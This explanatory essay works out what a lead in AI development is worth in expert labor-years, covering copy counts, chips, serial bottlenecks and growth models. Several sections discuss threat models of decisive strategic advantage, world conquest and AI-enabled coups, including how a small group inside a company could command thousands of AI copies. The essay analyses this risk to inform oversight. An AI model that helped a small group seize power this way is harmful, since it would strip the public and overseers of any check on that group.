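# Measuring a lead in AI by labor-years instead of calendar time

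## What it means to count a lead in labor-years

Counting a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) in labor-years means estimating how many years of expert work the leading developer can do with its model before its nearest rival has an equally able one. People usually measure such a lead in calendar time. If one company finishes a model in January and its nearest rival finishes an equally able one in April, the first company has a three-month lead. That measure is good enough for most technologies, because one firm's staff can do about as much work in three months as another's. It falls short when the model can do the work of skilled researchers and engineers, because the company can run many instances of it at once, and each may work faster than a person and without sleep. A company that had sole access to such a model for three months could do thousands of years of expert work in that time.

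Suppose the leading company runs 1,000 copies of its new model, and each copy does expert work at ten times the human rate. In a quarter of a year, the copies do 1,000 × 10 × 0.25 = 2,500 labor-years of work. The company would need 10,000 human experts to do as much in the same time.

The number of labor-years does not measure how far ahead the company is, which is what nearly all the disagreement on the subject is about. Some of the copies will have duplicated each other's work, and others will have sat idle until a test finished. Even the useful part of 2,500 years of work may advance the company's technology by less than one ordinary year of progress.

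### The terms and the conversion

A *calendar lead* is how long one developer has a given AI capability before its nearest rival does. A *labor-year* is the work one full-time human expert does in a year, used to measure the output of AI copies. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, working on its own task.

*Serial speed* is how much expert working time one copy completes per unit of calendar time. It includes the gain from working around the clock, which is large even for a copy no faster than a person. A year has 8,760 hours, and the average American worker works about 1,800 of them, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. A serial speed of ten can therefore mean a copy that works about twice as fast as a person and works around the clock.

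*Raw labor-years* are the number of copies times serial speed times calendar years, with no discount. That is the 2,500 of the example.

*Effective labor-years* are labor-years discounted for duplicated work, coordination and waiting. The loss from adding workers side by side is the *parallelization penalty*, which economists write as an exponent below 1 on the number of workers. With an exponent of 0.5, chosen for easy arithmetic, 1,000 copies count as the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If the copies also spend half their time waiting for results, the three months yield 32 × 10 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 40 effective labor-years.

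The exponent applies to the number of copies, not to their speed. Ten thousand copies at ordinary human speed would also produce 2,500 raw labor-years in three months, but under the same assumptions only about 12 effective ones. Extra speed adds more than extra copies because it doesn't increase the number of workers who have to coordinate. The exponent applies to human teams too, so 1,000 human researchers would produce about 4 effective labor-years in three months, a tenth of what the faster copies would.

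The *progress multiplier* is the pace of progress with AI labor divided by the pace without it. *Progress-years* are calendar years multiplied by the progress multiplier, and they measure how long the same progress would have taken without AI labor. If AI labor triples the pace, three calendar months bring 0.75 progress-years, or nine months of progress at the old pace.

| Quantity | Calculation in the example | Result |
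|---|---|---|
| Calendar lead | given | 3 months |
| Raw labor-years | 1,000 × 10 × 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Effective labor-years | √1,000 × 10 × 0.25 × 0.5 | about 40 |
| Progress-years | 0.25 × 3 | 0.75 |

The multiplier of 3, like the exponent, is an assumption. The definitions don't imply that 40 effective labor-years would triple the pace of progress. Estimating the multiplier requires a measurement or a model of how research turns work into results. With a multiplier of 1.2, the same 2,500 raw labor-years would have produced 0.3 progress-years, less than four months.

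*Uplift* is how much faster AI makes a person's own tasks, and it is easy to confuse with a progress multiplier. If a programmer writes code in half the time, the uplift on coding is 2, but if coding made up a third of the time from idea to result, the result arrives only 1.2 times as fast. The *net lead* is the leader's effective labor-years in a period minus those its rival gets from its own, weaker AI. A rival with 500 copies at five times human speed, under the same discounts, gets about 14 effective labor-years from the three months, so the leader's net lead is about 26.

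### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom laid much of the groundwork in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom considers a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom then imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which to the ten-thousandfold mind takes hours to reach the carpet. Bostrom uses the image to show how slow the outside world would seem. It also illustrates a limit on the speed-up, since the mind would have to wait those hours to learn whether the cup breaks.

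Bostrom distinguished this kind of speed from what many minds can do together. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, describes a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that does best at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel. Speed and the number of minds are the two factors in the raw labor-year formula, and the parallelization penalty reflects how well the work can be split.

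The book also argued that a lead in AI could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination (discussed in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, 2014). According to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought a head start of some months could be enough. In the discussion under Grace's post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He estimated that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He accepted that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. His estimate shows why a large lead in labor-years has to be compared with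 the labor of everyone else.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, treated a lead as worth more when progress is faster. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A three-year lead in such a period would be worth a lead of 30 to 300 years in the original Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo thought 30 years would have been enough for a great power to conquer the world. This calculation measures the lead in progress-years, with the pace of the Industrial Revolution as the old pace.

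The argument works only if rivals do not also catch up faster. Kokotajlo thought they might not, because leaks and espionage depend on people and institutions, which would speed up only a little. A common objection was that no single project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it would not have to, because every project can use whatever the others publish. The project with the most private innovations therefore stays ahead even if the others together produce far more. Kokotajlo presented this as an argument by historical analogy and was openly unsure about the rate of leaks, on which much of it depends.

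In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that soon after AI could automate AI research, there would be 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. The forecast appears in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across cognitive work generally.) Over three months, those researchers would do 2.5 billion raw labor-years of work. Aschenbrenner also forecast that a decade of improvement in algorithms would fit into one year. That is a progress multiplier of 10, so three months would produce 2.5 progress-years. In this bold forecast, the number of labor-years is therefore a billion times the number of progress-years.

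Aschenbrenner attributed the gap to limited *experiment compute*, the computing power used for research experiments rather than for running the AI workers. A million times more researchers would have no more of it than the human staff had, but he thought they could use it ten times as effectively. A thousand copies could spend the equivalent of a month checking the code before a single run. Colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding silly bugs and low-value tests would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Copies could also do most of their testing on small models and extrapolate to large ones.

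The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet add little to progress at the leading labs, and Bradbury attributed this to their lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that few academics had worked on large language models, and that those who did lacked the labs' private knowledge of how to train them. These points are fair, but they mostly explain why academics are a poor test case. They do not show that people with that knowledge and little computing power would have done much better.

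### Insiders with an unreleased model

A lead is usually measured between two companies, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar applied the argument to people inside one company, who have a model before the public does. They calculated that an AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a human and runs 24 hours a day, where a person works eight, does 30 days of human thinking in a day. At a hundred times human speed, it does 300 days of thinking. Companies were already using their models internally for months before release. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, and OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it the following April. Once AI progress speeds up, they argued, a delay of that length could mean an enormous gap in capability.

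The argument starts with the amount of work done and ends with the amount of progress made, and faster thinking alone doesn't justify that step. The support comes from a separate estimate by Davidson, who gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone brings as much progress as three years did at recent rates. Three years was roughly the time between OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Progress that fast would imply a multiplier of nine.

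Who inside the company would hold the advantage matters as much as its size. The three authors expected access to narrow as models grew more dangerous. Ordinary employees might lose access to the most powerful capabilities while a chief executive kept it, and once AI did the research, fewer human researchers would need the model. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said the danger comes from controlling powerful AI while being able to deny opponents anything similar. If everyone had the same systems, they could keep one another in check. The relevant quantity is therefore the net lead, measured against the rest of the company and the public instead of the rival.

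Insiders currently have less of an advantage than this picture suggests. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that an employee's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release sooner. Shlegeris expected the delays to grow again if one company pulled clearly ahead, and warned that far more would happen in two months if progress were fast. His guess covers only the value of what insiders know and leaves out the work they could get from an unreleased model, which is what labor-years count.

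The United States' lead in building atomic bombs depended on human labor. The Manhattan Project grew from little more than theory in late 1942 to 125,310 employees 22 months later, according to personnel records examined in Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Three full years at that peak would have come to under 380,000 labor-years, mostly spent building and running plants. At most a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the weapon. The project had to find, move and house everyone it used. Its construction crews turned over at 17 to 20 percent a month, and Wellerstein estimates that it went through about 485,000 people by August 1945. Even with spies inside the project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb, as Kokotajlo points out. The United States could not add labor at will during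 those years. More than 10,000 workers left at the end of the war, and the workforce kept shrinking until late 1946. A company with a trained model could teach one automated researcher and then make replicas, as Situational Awareness describes, so it would not have to hire workers or replace ones who resign.

### Serial bottlenecks, experiment latency and the outside world

The writer Kevin Kelly raised an early objection to Bostrom's picture, described in the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 6*. He argued that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. The strength of this objection depends on which slow processes are meant, and there are at least three, with different remedies.

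A *serial bottleneck* is a step that must wait for an earlier one and that extra workers cannot shorten. On a building site, roofers cannot start until the walls are up, so faster bricklayers would let them start sooner but more roofers would not. Much intellectual work has this form, since a mathematician cannot build on a lemma before someone has proved it. For steps that consist purely of thinking, greater serial speed therefore helps where more copies do not. Computer scientists call the resulting limit on parallel work Amdahl's law.

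*Experiment latency* is the time between starting a test and having its result. Suppose a baker is developing a sourdough recipe, and each loaf takes a day to rise and bake. A baker who thought ten times faster would still get only one result a day from each line of trials. A three-month lead therefore allows about 90 rounds of trial and correction, whether the baker's serial speed is 10 or 1,000. Greater speed also increases the labor lost to waiting, because a copy with a serial speed of 10 loses ten working days for every day it is idle.

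The baker has two ways to get more out of those 90 rounds. One is to buy more ovens and test twenty recipes at once, as an AI lab can run more experiments at once with more compute. The other is to get better at guessing which recipes are worth testing. In AI work, skill at choosing which experiments to run is called *research taste*. Neither makes a loaf rise sooner, though better methods can sometimes make AI experiments faster. The largest training runs take months, according to Aschenbrenner, but a lab that had made training a hundred thousand times more efficient could use a factor of ten of that gain to finish a run in days.

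Dependence on feedback from the outside world is harder to remove, because the developer does not control the process it is waiting for. A town's transport office could have AI draft a thousand bus timetables overnight and simulate every one. But the office can't find out whether people will leave their cars at home in January until that month, after the council has approved a timetable and the drivers have agreed to the shifts. Better simulations might spare the town a few winters of bad timetables, but the office would still have to wait for the first winter to test one. A three-month lead that begins in April would end before then.

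## How many AI workers a leader, an insider and a rival could run

The earlier example assumed 1,000 copies. The number a real company could run depends on how many AI chips it has, how many of them it uses to run AI workers, how much computing each worker needs and how fast each one works. Outsiders can estimate all four, but not precisely.

### From chips to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* goes through the steps for OpenAI in October 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counted the company's chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run finished models. Epoch AI assumed that chips doing this work reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, which gives about 10^25 calculations a day.

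Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model does about two calculations per active parameter (parameters are the numbers it learned in training). Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token took 100 to 600 billion calculations. OpenAI's chips could therefore produce some 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software added about a quarter more, which makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's final estimate was 19 trillion.

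Converting tokens into people is much harder, because a model may need far more tokens than a person to finish the same task. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a model needed the same number, OpenAI's chips could do the thinking of 80 million people. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with about 30,000 for an hour of human thought. That lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

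This figure already includes speed, because Epoch AI counted output in human workdays. Seven million workers could be 7 million copies working at human pace or far fewer copies working faster. Either way, they would do at least 1.75 million raw labor-years of work in three months. The 7 million figure is close to a ceiling because it counts every chip that was then serving customers. It covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

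In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed offers a rule of thumb that about half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labor on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, the same 480,000 chips could do the work of 2.9 million people, which is similar to the previous estimate. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rest on how AI performs on timed test tasks.

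An older method compares chips with the human brain, which by one common estimate does about 10^15 calculations a second. By this method, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's chips would amount to about 100,000 workers, roughly a seventieth of Epoch's main estimate.

The largest published estimates are also based on the brain's computing power. Forethought calculated that an AI company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI did as much with each calculation as the brain does. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 billion to 50 billion workers. An H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion calculations a second at the low precision used to run models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If each copy needed 10^15 calculations a second, a billion copies would need about 500 million H100s running at their full rated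 speed. That is about 290 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by 256. A billion copies by 2030 is therefore just about conceivable if the pace holds and the chips run near full speed, but 10 billion would take much more computing power. AI may need fewer calculations than a brain, though, and GPT-5 already needed far fewer on the tasks it could do. Forethought's assumption about quality is more demanding, because it requires the copies to surpass top human experts, which GPT-5 did not.

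All these counts go out of date quickly. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If a leader's own costs fell at that rate, it could run almost twice as many copies at the end of a three-month lead as at the start, without buying more chips.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it serves hundreds of copies at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, so total output is high but each copy writes slowly. If a company spreads the model over several chips and runs only a few copies, each copy writes much faster but total output drops.

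Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, calculated how many AI copies could run on 1,000 of the specialized chips he expected a leading company to have in 2027. The extremes were 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each and 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

The slow copies produce about 15 times as many raw labor-years as the fast copies. With the parallelization exponent of 0.5 from the earlier example, however, the fast copies do about 40 percent more useful work. The two arrangements do the same amount at an exponent of about 0.56. A company that tried to maximize its raw labor-years could therefore end up with less useful work, and nobody knows the exponent for AI workers well enough to say which arrangement is better.

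Dean expected companies to choose something in between. For early 2027 he forecast 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, or about 20 times human thinking speed, and for the end of that year 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Copies that think 20 times as fast as a person and never stop have a serial speed of nearly 100, so the 300,000 copies would do about 7 million raw labor-years in three months.

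That is probably too high, because it assumes a model gets as much done per token as a person does. If the copies needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, each would take between 7 and 72 minutes to do an hour of expert work. Their serial speed would then be between 4 and 40, and three months would yield 0.3 to 3 million raw labor-years. Later models may need fewer tokens, but a copy's working speed will still depend on its tokens per task as well as how fast it thinks.

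The number of chips was easier to forecast. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which fits the forecast.

### Workers and experiments on the same chips

AI workers that do research need to run experiments, which use the same kind of chips as the workers do. The more chips a company uses to run AI workers, the fewer it has left to test their ideas.

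Dean forecast that by late 2027 a leading company would use 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments, up from 1 and 4 percent respectively in 2024. He kept the researchers' share at 6 percent because a larger share would leave the company too little computing power to test its ideas.

Even so, the chips would be spread thinly. By his estimates, OpenAI had about 10 experiment chips per employee in 2024, and each AI researcher would have about 3 in early 2027. Each AI researcher would also think 20 times as fast as a person, so it would have about a sixtieth of the experiment compute that the human staff had for the same amount of thinking.

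There is little public evidence on how companies divide their chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no data on how much of the labs' research spending goes to running AI workers. They treat computing power for workers and for experiments as separate inputs, so a shortage of either can hold back research. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research and development compute on final training runs and 90 percent on experiments. They count any training that did not directly go into a released product as an experiment, which is a much broader definition than Dean's.

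OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.6* (July 9, 2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write and fix OpenAI's own code) grew 100-fold in six months. Internal token use by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI added that these figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

OpenAI did not publish the starting share. It must have been 1 percent or less, because a 100-fold increase from anything higher would exceed 100 percent. The new share could be 1 percent of research compute or 50 percent, which would mean very different numbers of AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 100-fold increase but still think AI workers probably account for a small part of research spending compared with staff and experiments. Growth this fast at least shows that a company can greatly expand its AI workforce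 within a single lead.

### What a small group could get

Suppose a company runs 200,000 copies of an AI at 50 times human serial speed, and an executive with a few allies controls 1 percent of them. In three months, the group gets 2,000 × 50 × 0.25 = 25,000 raw labor-years. Doing as much in that time would take 100,000 human experts.

With the discounts from the earlier example (an exponent of 0.5 and half the time lost to waiting), the group gets about 280 effective labor-years, and the company's other 198,000 copies produce about 2,780. One percent of the copies therefore does a tenth as much useful work as all the rest, because a small workforce loses less to duplication and coordination. If the other copies worked against the group, they would still do about ten times as much useful work. The group has an advantage over people who have no copies and over colleagues whose copies are working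 on something else.

The calculation assumes that each copy is as good as a full-time expert at whatever the group wants done. If the copies often needed help, the group would soon run out of time to give it. Five people work 1.25 labor-years in three months, so each hour of their time would have to cover 20,000 hours of the copies' work. They could set goals and check a few results, but not supervise the work in the usual sense. The calculation also assumes that the copies are willing to do the work. A model that refused or reported some of the tasks would be much less useful to the group.

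The group would also need chips. At half an H100-hour per expert hour, 25,000 labor-years would take about 10,000 H100s for three months, or 0.6 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A stronger model might need more. AI research would also require chips for experiments, nearly 60,000 more at the ratio Dean forecast for late 2027. Legal analysis, political planning or looking for flaws in software would need far fewer extra chips, so a small group could do that kind of work more easily than it could build a better model in secret.

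Senior figures in an AI project may find it easiest to get chips. Forethought warned that they have a lot of influence over who gets computing power and may be able to steer more of it to their own projects. It recommended that projects using a lot of compute need approval from more people. It also warned that giving others access to a model does not solve the problem if a few people keep most of the computing power needed to get the best out of it. For example, an executive running 2,000 copies of a model would have 20 times as many AI workers as a hundred employees running one copy each.

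### What the rival's own AI takes away

A rival has AI workers too, so the leader's total overstates its advantage. The net lead subtracts the rival's effective labor-years:

**Net lead = T × u × (S₁ × N₁^a − S₂ × N₂^a)**

Here T is the length of the period in years, u is the share of time not lost to waiting, and a is the parallelization exponent. S₁ and N₁ are the leader's serial speed and number of copies, and S₂ and N₂ are the rival's. For simplicity, the formula uses the same u and a for both.

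The largest companies do not differ much in chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap heavily. If the two had equally good AI and ran it on the same share of their chips, then assuming an exponent of 0.5, DeepMind would get about 95 percent as many effective labor-years as OpenAI. The other four companies together had two and a half times OpenAI's computing power. The order can change quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

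The leader's advantage therefore depends mostly on how good the rival's AI is. Suppose the leader runs 200,000 copies at a serial speed of 50 for three months. One possible rival runs as many copies, but they make more mistakes and have to redo more work, so their serial speed is 40. Another has not yet reached full automation. Its AI can do 80 percent of research work, and its 2,000 human researchers have to do the rest. Even if the AI did its part instantly, this rival would have at most the equivalent of 2,000 researchers working at five times human speed.

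| | Raw labor-years | Effective labor-years | Leader's net lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2,500,000 | about 2,800 | |
| Rival with slightly weaker AI | 2,000,000 | about 2,240 | about 560 |
| Rival with 80 percent automation | 2,500 | about 28 | about 2,770 |

The leader keeps only a fifth of its effective labor-years as a net lead over the slightly weaker rival, but almost all of them over the rival that still depends on people. Both rivals could be three months behind. The same calendar lead can be worth five times as many labor-years if it falls in the months when the leader's AI no longer needs people and the rival's still does.

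The sharp difference comes partly from assuming that the remaining human work can't be avoided. Under that assumption, even a rival with 99 percent automation gets only about 560 effective labor-years, because people still have to do the last 1 percent. A real company would soon look for ways around this limit. It could drop some of the human steps, accept worse results on others, or give the AI problems that don't involve them. How much of the leader's advantage remains depends on how well these workarounds perform, which no company has yet had to test.

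### How far apart developers are now

The gap between the leading American companies in 2026 has been so small that which one is ahead depends on the test. In July, OpenAI compared its new GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sol was one point behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability. That is about a quarter of the gap between Sol and OpenAI's previous model. Sol was 13 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional tasks, and 15 points behind on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. If each company releases a new model every few months, the calendar lead in overall ability would be only weeks. Either company might still be well ahead in the skills that matter most for automating research.

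The gap to Chinese models is longer. GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips.) In October 2026, it performed at the level that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This comparison covers only cybersecurity. Chinese and American companies may both have better models that they have not released, and any that the American companies keep to themselves add to their lead. A small group inside a company can lead the public by roughly half a year at most, plus however long the company has kept its newest model private, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model that is about half a year behind the best released one.

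Copies are cheaper to run by the time a rival catches up. If costs keep falling by 47 percent every three months, a given capability costs about a quarter as much after six and a half months, so the same money runs about four times as many copies. But Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If their computing budgets were also a tenth as large, they could run about 40 percent as many copies on reaching a given capability as the two American companies could when they first had it. The American companies would also have had about half a year to build something better.

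## What economic models say about turning labor into progress

The progress multiplier of 3 in the opening example was an assumption. Economists try to calculate such multipliers with models that relate research labor to the pace of progress. The four models relevant to a lead in AI differ mainly in what limits the progress that labor can produce: steps that take a fixed amount of time, workers who duplicate each other's work, a shortage of experiments, or a cap on how many workers a project can use at once.

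### Steps that labor cannot shorten

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier as the limit on parallel work, has a simple formula:

**Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)**

Here p is the share of the time that extra labor or speed can shorten, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI can speed up work that takes up nine tenths of the time. If that part becomes ten times as fast, the whole becomes 5.3 times as fast, and if it becomes a thousand times as fast, the whole becomes 9.9 times as fast. The overall speedup never reaches 10 times, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

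In AI research, the part that stays the same is often the time experiments take to run. Suppose a researcher spends nine days designing a test, writing the code and studying the results, and the experiment itself runs for one day. A copy with a serial speed of 50 does the nine days of work in 0.18 days, so the whole cycle takes 1.18 days and goes 8.5 times as fast. If the experiment ran for three of the ten days, the cycle could go at most 3.3 times as fast, however fast the copy worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions that machine learning researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish.

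Training a whole new model takes much longer. The largest runs can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A company that needs three months of research and then three months of training for each new model could at most double its pace, even if its AI did the research instantly. During a three-month lead, it could finish one training run only if it started on the first day, and its rival would catch up just as the new model was ready.

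The company would therefore have to use most of its labor-years on something other than a full training run. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model with further training after the main run, which takes less time than a new full run. They also expect better training methods to shorten the run needed to reach a given capability. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also treats months-long training as one of the two main obstacles to very fast progress, and calls workarounds plausible.

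These workarounds point to the weakness of Amdahl's law, which takes the list of steps as given. A company with a great deal of labor would change the list. It could stop unpromising experiments early, or prepare for every likely result while a test was still running. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) offers a more flexible model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law allows for the first two but fixes the third by assuming that no amount of design work can make up for a missing experiment.

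### The penalty for adding workers

Amdahl's law covers speed. For the number of workers, most forecasts of AI progress use a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

**Growth rate of technology = constant × (researchers)^λ × (technology level)^−β**

The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. With a λ of 0.4, 50 times the workers count as about 5 times as many. With 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, they count as about 19 times as many. A separate exponent, β (beta), reflects that researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort than the last.

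The evidence on λ is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some support for a value above 0.5, and a study that puts it closer to 1 for AI. The study attributes about half of the apparent penalty for adding researchers to the less able people a field takes in as it grows. Copies of one model would not get worse as their number grew.

The penalty doesn't apply to serial speed, because it comes from people working at the same time. Ten researchers who work for 50 years can keep building on what they have already found. Five hundred researchers who work for one year do the same number of labor-years, but most of them start before there are results to build on, and many try the same thing. If the ten researchers worked 50 times as fast, they would do their 50 years of work in one year and still learn from each other in the same order, so the pace of progress would rise by the full factor of 50.

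That holds only if the experiments also run 50 times as fast. If one day in ten goes to an experiment of fixed length, the gain from speed drops to 8.5, as in the earlier example. Running 50 times as many copies at the old speed would give a gain of 5 with a λ of 0.4 and 19 with a λ of 0.75. The two approaches give equal gains when λ is about 0.55. Faster copies therefore help more than extra copies only if the parallelization penalty is severe or the waits for experiments are short.

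MacAskill and Moorhouse used the Jones model to estimate what AI could do for technology as a whole. Their calculation starts when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing at that point. Each year, the computing power for running AI still doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year and ten-million-fold over a decade.

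The calculation assumes that λ is 0.75. It sets β at 2.4, which economists had estimated under the same assumption from the growth of the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. At the old pace, the number of researchers grew 4 percent a year and productivity grew 1.25 percent. With AI, the level of technology would be about 50 times as high after ten years, a gain that would have taken more than 300 years at the old pace. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort would thus speed up progress about 30-fold on average. A century of progress in a decade would require effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year.

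A lead lasts months, so the size of the initial jump in the pace of progress matters more than growth over a decade. To raise that pace tenfold at once, a company needs 21.5 times as many researchers if λ is 0.75, and more than 300 times as many if λ is 0.4.

The model's great weakness is that it has to be extrapolated far beyond the data. As Chan and colleagues point out, economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, which is no evidence of what a ten-million-fold increase would do. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an alternative that replaces the power of λ with a logarithm, chosen so that a few percent more researchers have the same effect today as in the original formula. If ideas did not get harder to find, ten million times the effort would raise the pace about 178,000-fold under the original formula but 13-fold under the logarithm. The two formulas are nearly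 impossible to tell apart in historical data. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with the logarithm a tenfold acceleration is no longer clear, especially once ideas do get harder to find.

### When experiments run short

The Jones formula has only one input, labor. AI research also needs experiment compute, and a company can't quickly get more of it during a short lead. Economists model two inputs with a CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

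**Pace = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

K is experiment compute and L is research labor, with today's level of each set to 1. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, meaning a company needs some of both and cannot make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

If compute stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight, and ρ is −1, the formula becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / L), which is Amdahl's law with half of the work fixed. As labor (L) grows without limit, 0.5 / L approaches 0 and the pace approaches a ceiling of 2. For any other negative ρ, L^ρ also approaches 0, and the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that is 2^5, or 32.

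| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with 1 million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy that range from −1.2 to −0.15. These values imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. The paper sets out the argument that compute will be a bottleneck, along with Davidson's objections to it. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that progress driven by software alone would soon fizzle out.

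The ceiling is also very sensitive to α. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute and labor have equal weights, 6 if compute has 70 percent of the weight, and about 400 if compute has 30 percent. Davidson calls this parameter less important than ρ and uses equal weights throughout, so his ceilings are less certain than they look.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between labor and compute inside AI companies instead of using an estimate from manufacturing. They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Progress from adding labor alone has a ceiling if σ is below 1, where labor and compute are complements, but not if σ is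 above 1, where they are substitutes.

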